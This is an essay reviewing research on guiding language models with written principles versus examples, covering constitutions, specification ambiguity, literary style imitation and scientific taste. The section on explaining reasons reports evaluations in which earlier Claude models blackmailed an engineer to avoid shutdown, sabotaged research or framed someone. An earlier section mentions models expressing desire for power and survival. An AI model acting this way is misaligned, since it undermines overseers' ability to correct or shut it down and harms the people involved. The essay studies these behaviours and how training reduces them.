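Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how short a constitution could be. They wanted to discourage models from expressing five attitudes, including a desire for power and a desire to survive. They wrote four principles about each attitude for one reward model, and used a single general idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", for another. They tested both on questions such as whether the model would say it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals.

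The general principle worked slightly less well than the twenty specific ones on these questions, but it was better than a reward model trained on human feedback at recognizing more conventional harms. Crowdworkers judged a language model trained with the general principle to be almost as harmless as one trained with a longer constitution.

The phrase "best for humanity" contains almost no ethics, so the model must have supplied nearly all of it. Only the largest models could do this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short text can direct a capable reader to judgment it already has, but it doesn't show that the text conveyed judgment. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model will interpret the phrase using its training data, which represent some perspectives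 better than others, and that developers may not notice the bias before release.

Specific rules give developers more control. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes training models on examples generated from a provider's long, detailed rules, including examples near the limit of what a rule allows. The models then followed the rules more closely without losing general ability or becoming overcautious. This is evidence that models can learn detailed instructions, but following a rule closely is useful only when the rule is right.

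### Different readings of the same principle

If a principle leaves much to its reader, different models may apply it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes measuring a rule's ambiguity by how much reasonable interpreters disagree about it. An interpretation counts as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical support, and doesn't contradict itself. When the only verdicts are "complies" and "doesn't comply", the measure, called entropy, is

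ambiguity = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of interpreters who think the answer complies. If all ten of ten interpreters agree, the ambiguity is 0. It is 0.47 if one dissents, and reaches its maximum of 1 if they split five to five.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a search for such cases. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values, and gave them to twelve leading models. A scenario might ask for feedback on a dying man's bad novel, where honesty conflicts with kindness. In scenarios where the models disagreed most, their answers violated the developers' written specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers found contradictory principles, ambiguous phrases, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one. According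 to *Mind the Gap* (2026), even models trained on the same specification behaved differently.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the models' other training, since two models can interpret a sentence the same way and still give it different weight. Agreement also doesn't prove that a principle is clear. Han and Kim's AI judges agreed with one another more after a model rewrote some of the criteria, but they agreed no more with the human experts.

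*Statutory Construction* borrows two remedies from law: restricting how interpreters may read a rule and rewriting the rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes adding cases that people have already decided, like the precedents courts rely on. For the dying novelist, a developer could attach two or three replies that experienced editors consider honest and kind.

### Why Anthropic explains its principles

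In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) gives an example of the older style, an instruction to choose the response that is least racist or sexist. The new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), accepts that rules have advantages. People can predict what a rule will lead to and see when a model has broken it, and it is harder for users to argue a model out of following one. But rules don't cover every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose.

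One of the two reasons Askell and colleagues give for relying mainly on judgment is that Claude is capable enough to use it, just as employers trust experienced professionals to work without a rigid checklist. The physicians who scored badly on a psychiatric checklist because they skipped unnecessary questions illustrate this well.

Their other reason is that a rule can teach a model more than the rule itself. Suppose developers train Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this wouldn't help. Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and behave accordingly elsewhere. If this is right, a bad rubric item could do harm far outside its own task.

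The document still contains a few firm rules, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people would exploit flexibility. A hospital might similarly let its doctors decide how to break bad news but require them all to check a patient's allergies.

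Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect standards that users might not mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a programmer who wants help with a bug probably doesn't want the program rewritten in a different language. The constitution doesn't and couldn't list these standards, but it does say that they exist, and it leaves Claude to infer them.

### Whether reasons carry over to new cases

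*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether explanations help. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example conversations and measured how often it then committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They measured each set's size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

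| Additional training examples | Size (tokens) | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The model behaves well and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

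Training the model on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples in which the model also discussed its values worked much better, even when the two sets contained the same number of conversations. To produce the better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules, then deleted these instructions before training. The model therefore learned from examples that written principles had improved.

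The advice conversations are the best evidence that reasons carry over to new cases. In these, a user asks what to do about an ethical problem and Claude only gives advice, whereas in the test Claude has to act. The most important step in preparing the conversations was having Claude reread each one alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite its reply to fit. Without this step, nearly all of the improvement disappeared.

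In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories weren't about the situations in the test. They conclude that principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seems to work best.

These results support the new constitution's approach, but they don't test its main claim directly. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples of good behaviour with and without reasons, but they did not compare constitutions that state the same rules with and without explanation. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways, since the extra instructions could have made the replies more careful in general.

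The test also had answers that almost everyone would accept. People don't need expertise to see that blackmail is wrong, and Claude could already write good advice about it when given the constitution. A model might give an excellent explanation of why tact matters with a frightened patient and still write the patient a tactless reply.

### Imitating authors from notes or from their books

Literary style is a better test of tacit knowledge, because good readers recognize an author's voice more easily than they can describe it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared two ways of teaching literary style to a model. Prompting gives the model instructions and examples without changing it, while fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on chosen examples.

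Doctoral students in English literature selected 20 excerpts from each of 50 celebrated authors and wrote a description of each author's style. The description for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, for example, mentions anecdotes, irony, satire, and Igbo phrases followed by translations. Three writers from leading American graduate programmes received an author's excerpts and style description with an outline of a scene, and each wrote up to 450 words in that author's style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material.

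The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o summarize each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the passages. The training instructions named the author but didn't describe the style.

Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 other college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. To convert a ratio into a percentage of choices, the formula is

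share choosing AI = √ratio / (1 + √ratio)

The trained writers' ratio of 8.16 for the style of the fine-tuned models therefore corresponds to 74%.

| Share of choices favouring the AI passage | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, trained writers judging | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted models, general readers judging | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models, trained writers judging | 74% | 58% |
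| Fine-tuned models, general readers judging | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. The reversal is very clear for style but less clear for quality, where the true figure could be between about 52% and 63%. The models evidently learned something from the books that they hadn't learned from the notes and 20 excerpts.

The general readers would have been poor teachers for the prompted models. They slightly preferred those models' prose to the trained writers' and barely agreed with one another, while the trained writers agreed moderately well. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), general readers mostly explained their preferences in terms of flow and clarity. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and access to a character's inner life, so they could explain much of what they noticed when comparing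 two passages. But some began to question their criteria after learning that they had preferred a machine's work, so the criteria may not have been very firm.

The prompted models were given examples too, so the experiment is not simply a contrast between telling and showing, although it is often read that way. The human writers worked from the same notes and excerpts, and experts much preferred their passages to the prompted models'. This material was therefore enough for people with years of training in fiction, although some of them had surely read the authors before. This fits the view that the value of a text depends on the skill of its reader.

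The prompted models may also have represented the style accurately but been unable to suppress their default habits. An AI detector flagged 97% of their passages as AI-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. Clichés partly explained why the trained writers disliked the passages it flagged, and fine-tuning on any good novels might have removed many of those clichés. To find out how much the fine-tuned models learned about a particular author, someone could fine-tune a model on Margaret Atwood's books, ask it to imitate Kazuo Ishiguro using the notes, and compare its writing with that of a model fine-tuned on Ishiguro's books.

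Several other differences favoured the fine-tuned models. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrases in the fine-tuned models' passages, and they regenerated any passage that left out part of the outline. The prompted results also came from three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results came from one model and 30 authors.

The amount of data differed even more. Two novels contain at least 100,000 words, while 20 excerpts of 400 words would contain 8,000. Among the fine-tuned models, more data made almost no difference to how well the imitation did, although the researchers had only two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. This suggests a fairly small body of work is enough, but nobody fine-tuned a model on just the 20 excerpts.

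### Learning scientific taste from a field's decisions

Researchers have made similar comparisons with scientific taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions as a record of experts' choices. They reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it. Models had to predict which of four journal tiers had published each article. In management research, they trained models on 4,479 pitches labelled by tier and tested them on 120 others.

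| Who predicted the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven leading models with an expert-derived rubric, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and editorial board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of those experts, excluding ties | 41.6% |
| A model trained to write out its reasoning first | 40.3% |
| Best model trained directly on the labels | 59.2% |

Gong and colleagues go too far in concluding that "Tacit standards do not survive the channel of explicit instruction". Many of the leading models' mistakes came from misplacing the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest. When the task was to pick which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after, and three other leading models scored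 between 74% and 79%. So even models that hadn't seen the labelled pitches were much better at ranking ideas than the table suggests. A few dozen labelled examples beside the rubric might have corrected many of the errors in assigning tiers by showing where the boundaries lie.

The journal tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. Editors see an article's methods and results, which the pitches left out, and may accept an article on a dull question because its data are excellent. The fine-tuned models may have learned which topics are fashionable in the top journals. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same type of model trained on newer articles. Gong and colleagues attribute the gap to rising standards, but changing fashions could also explain it.

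Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, found a much smaller advantage for training. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. One model's accuracy improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it did equally well on papers from the year after its training data ended. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the difference of about one point could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 had no rubric either, so it evidently already had much of the ability that training on citations could provide.

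Part of the smaller models' improvement had little to do with taste. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the two appeared in the opposite order. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far below chance, probably because it usually chose a paper by its position.

The two experiments also had different results for models that wrote out their reasons. In the management test, a model that learned to write out its reasons did worse than models that learned only the labels, which resembles what happened to Wilson and Schooler's jam tasters. Tong and colleagues' models also wrote out their reasons, but did very well. The training methods and amounts of data differed, so it is too early to conclude that writing out reasons harms this kind of judgment.

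Recognizing a promising paper is also easier than proposing one. In *IdeaTaste*, experts who didn't know the source rated AI proposals below papers that people published the following year, especially on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had found excellent ideas everyone else had missed.

### Comparisons that control the examples

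When people can state a rule completely, telling a model the rule can work better than training it on examples. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) describes a test with rules that a model didn't know. Given a sheet of the rules, the model answered 98.3% of new questions correctly. After training on questions about the rules, and without the sheet, it correctly answered 87.5% of the most direct type of new question. The two figures cover somewhat different questions, but the results show no sign that training taught the model anything missing from the sheet.

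*Watch and Learn* (2026) reports a rare comparison of training with and without stated rules on the same examples. The researchers trained one copy of a model to infer a rule from a few demonstrations with images and apply it to a new image. They trained a second copy on the same demonstrations in the same order, but also stated the rule in words. The first copy improved by 17.0 and 22.0 points on two sets of tests, and the second by 12.1 and 12.3. A third copy, given the stated rules but no demonstrations, scored 61.5 on one set of tasks, compared with 59.0 for the untrained model and 76.2 for the copy given only demonstrations.

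The likely explanation is that a model given the rule has less need to learn from the demonstrations. The tests measured how well models learn from new demonstrations, so they favoured the copy that had practised doing that. Still, the result suggests a risk for developers who put a rubric beside marked examples. If the rubric includes the phrase "appropriately reassuring" and the examples show how much reassurance a physician thinks appropriate, a model could come to rely on the phrase and learn too little from the examples.

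Nobody has yet run an equally controlled test with experts' work. Such a test for the imitations of authors would need at least four versions of the same model: one with only the style notes, one with the notes and 20 excerpts, one fine-tuned on those 20 excerpts, and one fine-tuned on the complete works. If fine-tuning on the excerpts worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on the complete works, the advantage would come mostly from fine-tuning itself. If it worked no better than giving the model the notes and excerpts, the amount of data would be the more likely explanation.
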